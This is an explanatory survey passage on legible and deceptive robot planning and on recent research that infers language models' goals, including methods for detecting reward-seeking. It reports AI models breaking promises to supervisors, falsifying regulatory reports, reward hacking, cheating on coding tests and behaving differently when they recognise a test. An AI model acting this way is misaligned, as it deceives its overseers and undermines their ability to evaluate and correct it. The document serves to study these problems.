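Many of these methods need specially written planning software, but *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses existing programs. A standard planner first produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each step of each plan, the method estimates what an observer would infer. It does this with a variation on Ramírez and Geffner's approach that compares the optimal plan for a goal with the optimal one that contains the actions so far. It then picks the plan with the highest average legibility minus γ times its length, where the designer sets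 γ.

The observer may not know the same facts as the robot. In one example, a rescue robot searches a building while its commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles missing from the map, so it plans its route around them but judges how the route will look to someone who doesn't know they are there.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine types of planning problem, with ten problems of each type and four possible goals in each. The table shows some of the results when the observer saw every action. Each figure is a multiple of the value for the shortest plan, so a plan with a legibility of 2 is twice as legible as the shortest plan, and one with a length of 2 is twice as long.

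| Type of problem | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student activities on a campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Delivering packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Moving keys around a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Breaking into computers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the campus, a slightly longer plan was much more legible. In the last two types of problem, the method could make the goal little or no clearer. With packages and blocks, the plans could include loops of actions that raised the score without achieving anything else, and a small penalty for length removed many of these loops. At γ = 0.1, the method nearly always returned a plan like the shortest one. When the simulated observer missed some actions, legibility rose in some types of problem and fell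 in others, so a designer would have to test each new task. Persiani and Hellström left tests with human observers to future work.

### The price of a wrong observer

Even with standard software, the calculation takes a lot of computing time. With 200 plans of 17 steps and four goals, Persiani and Hellström's method may have to solve up to 13,600 planning problems to choose one plan, although plans that begin in the same way can share results. Lepers and colleagues allowed their solver an hour for each small maze, and legible behaviour took much longer to compute than predictable behaviour. Either method could plan a delivery in advance, but a robot that has to respond to a person as they move would need a much faster one.

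More computing power would not correct a wrong model of the observer. Kulkarni and colleagues state that their problem is solvable when the actor knows both observers' sensors and prior knowledge, but an adversary has good reason to hide its own. If the adversary in the truck example had secretly obtained the barcode database, loading both packages from factory A would reveal the exact pair to it.

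If an observer only keeps a list of possible states and has better sensors than the actor assumed, it can rule out at least as many goals as planned. This is safe when the observer is a friend, but when it is an adversary, the guarantee that at least k goals remain possible no longer holds. A careful designer would therefore assume that the friend sees less than it probably does and that the adversary sees more. These assumptions reduce the number of plans that work, and in the truck example they leave none.

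## Reading the goals of language models from what they do (2024 to 2026)

The developers of a language model are unusual observers because they built the system they observe. They know how they trained it and can test it as often as they like, but they still have to infer which goal, if any, it acquired.

### Why the training signal does not settle the goal

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader might be a program that tests the model's code, or a neural network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

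A language model's developers know what the grader rewarded, but several goals can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a program that earned reward in a video game for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. A language model that earned high scores for helpful answers might have learned to help the user, to follow its developers' wishes, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, these goals produce the same answers.

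### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, treated a model that had gone through RLHF as the expert. In their formal description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and a finished answer is a demonstration. In practice, their program scored finished answers with

R(o) = w·h(o) + b,

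where h(o) is the list of numbers that represents the answer o inside the model. The program looked for weights w that gave non-toxic text a higher reward than toxic text.

The researchers had trained the expert themselves, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so they could check the result. They used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. As a second check, they used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table shows how likely each model was to produce toxic text.

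| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the larger model is weak evidence, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that developers could treat such low accuracy as a sign of poor training. However, an auditor who didn't know the true reward could not calculate the accuracy, and low accuracy might also mean that the inference had failed.

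Identifiability was again a problem. The program produced 60 reward functions during training, and eight of them performed similarly well, even though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That helps in training another model, but an auditor needs to know which reward describes the original model. The examples also contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, so the observer already knew which property to look for.

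Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir had done. To simplify the problem, they treated the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. For each prompt, they compared an answer from the model after RLHF with one from the model before it. They assumed that a noisily rational actor preferred the first answer, and that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The trained model never chose between the two answers, so they inferred the preference only from which version of the model wrote each one.

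Bou and colleagues tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the largest model, the inferred reward ranked the pairs correctly 77 per cent of the time for toxicity and 73 per cent for helpfulness. They supplied the pairs in five rounds, and the distribution over rewards narrowed with each round. The narrowing is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, because more data usually narrows such a distribution even when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

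Training a model on the inferred reward was a harder test. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Measuring accuracy on pairs would not have revealed this difference. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in one round was right 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.2 per cent for one inferred in five rounds.

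### Recovering what training changed

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, inferred the reward from how RLHF changes the probability of each answer. If π₀ is the model before RLHF and π₁ the model after it, then in a standard form of RLHF

π₁(answer | prompt) ∝ π₀(answer | prompt) × exp(R / k),

where k limits how far training moves the model. If training made one answer four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first answer's reward is higher by k log 4.

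Their program learned to score answers by picking out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four from the earlier model. They tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 judged these almost as good as the originals, preferring their answers 46 to 49 per cent of the time.

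This does not show that the original model pursues the recovered reward. In the same study, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward function, reproduced the original slightly better. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour and that they can break into parts. They split the recovered reward into features, such as unnecessary caveats and repetition, and looked for those that contributed more than usual in known examples of reward hacking. The resulting score separated hacked answers from others well, but somebody first had to collect and label 100 to 500 examples, so the method is of limited use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

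*Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to examples that the recovered reward scores incorrectly or with high uncertainty. *rePIRL* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to train reasoning models rather than to audit them.

### Whether a goal helps to predict behaviour at all

Inverse reinforcement learning will find a reward function for almost any behaviour, including behaviour with no goal behind it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much assuming a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

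For a given goal, their method predicts the actions of a noisily rational actor, using whichever β fits best. The score for a decision with n possible actions is the average of

log P_β(action) − log(1/n),

which compares the prediction with a random guess. Scores for successive decisions add up. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the method allows β to be negative.

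The score depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. If "producing exactly this text" counts as a goal, any model that always gives the same answer to a prompt gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output. The observer has to specify an effect on the world and be able to try out different policies in that setting. Their tests used a grid of only 40 squares.

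*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Other researchers have tried to separate a lack of motivation from a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues took a model's abilities into account and found that goal-directedness differs from performance.

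Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to reach a goal square on a text map. Some maps had a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs on these maps, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association, although an observer might infer that the model wanted keys.

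They also trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of its own position, the walls and the goal from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may have come from a mistaken map and not from a different goal. But a faulty reconstruction would also make some wrong moves look right by chance. The researchers also altered the internal activity, one layer at a time, at the tokens from which they had read the map. The model's moves did not change, so they could not confirm that the map guided its behaviour.

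### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how reward-seeking a model is, meaning how much its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which behaviour the grader wants and which the users or developers want.

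To instil the beliefs, they train each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents don't describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both styles work equally well, and the task itself gives the model little reason to prefer either.

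| What the copy has learned | If it follows the grader | If it follows the developers | If it follows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions, developers prefer loops | More comprehensions | More loops | Usual style |
| Grader prefers loops, developers prefer comprehensions | More loops | More comprehensions | Usual style |

The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions. A positive difference means the grader has more influence than the developers.

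The two preferences must conflict. In an early version, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and began using comprehensions. A helpful model could similarly reason that users probably want whatever the grader rewards. When the documents state that the users or developers want the opposite, this reasoning no longer explains a shift towards what the grader rewards.

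Researchers can check such a method on models whose goals they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one for this purpose, a replica of an earlier model with a hidden objective, which four teams had investigated. Højmark and colleagues trained three models from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

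They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

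### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of coding style choice (three in all), pair of parties, and direction of preference between them. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to each of the others grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

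The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but uneven on two other main evaluations, and the researchers don't know why.

They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs for its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of broken to kept promises, which makes comparisons fairer when rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

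| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

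Højmark and colleagues examined alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. They found none that adequately explained the results. The changes were small in pairings without the grader, which is also evidence against a general increase in attention to the documents. The researchers add that flaws in the documents could not explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint received the same ones. That argument is weaker, because a later checkpoint could be more sensitive to some difference between the documents about graders and the rest.

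The training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated tasks. The o3 results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader came to matter more, although this evidence comes from a single training run. The results do not identify one final goal. The method cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could just as plausibly produce several motivations close to reward-seeking.

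### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a developer tests whether a model keeps a promise, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to value honesty or to care only about its score. If an honest model would keep the promise 90 per cent of the time and a score-seeking model 30 per cent, one kept promise raises the probability that the model values honesty to 75 per cent. But a score-seeking model that recognises the test and expects honesty to score well may also keep the promise 90 per cent of the time. The probability then stays at 50 per cent, however often the developer repeats the test.

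*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identifiability results in inverse reinforcement learning typically assume that the actor's policy does not depend on how the observer collects data. A model that behaves differently under evaluation violates this assumption, so a finite number of tests may be unable to identify its goal.

Developers have reported signs of such awareness. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of cases. When a user asked one late checkpoint for an odd number, it noticed a stray piece of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. By contrast, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers picked these two examples as illustrations,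 so they don't measure how common either response is, but they show why stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test. A model whose goal is to please its evaluators might follow the stated preference, or might refuse because it guesses that they would prefer that.

Written reasoning does not always reveal this awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards, in which the company reports on its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. When Anthropic's researchers counteracted the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned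 less reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that these findings do not measure reward-seeking directly, since a model can be aware of a grader without aiming to satisfy it.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would resemble the deceptive robots, though researchers programmed those robots to mislead their observers. The o3 experiment measured how a model responds to beliefs about its grader. It did not test whether the model works out what its developers will infer from its behaviour, or acts to change their conclusions.

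Instilling beliefs through documents reduces the problem of recognition, because the conflict no longer has to appear in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case in which a model doubted the new beliefs, but they expect that more capable models might notice them and hide their real preferences. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, developers would not know whether the model had no such tendency or the documents had failed to instil the beliefs.
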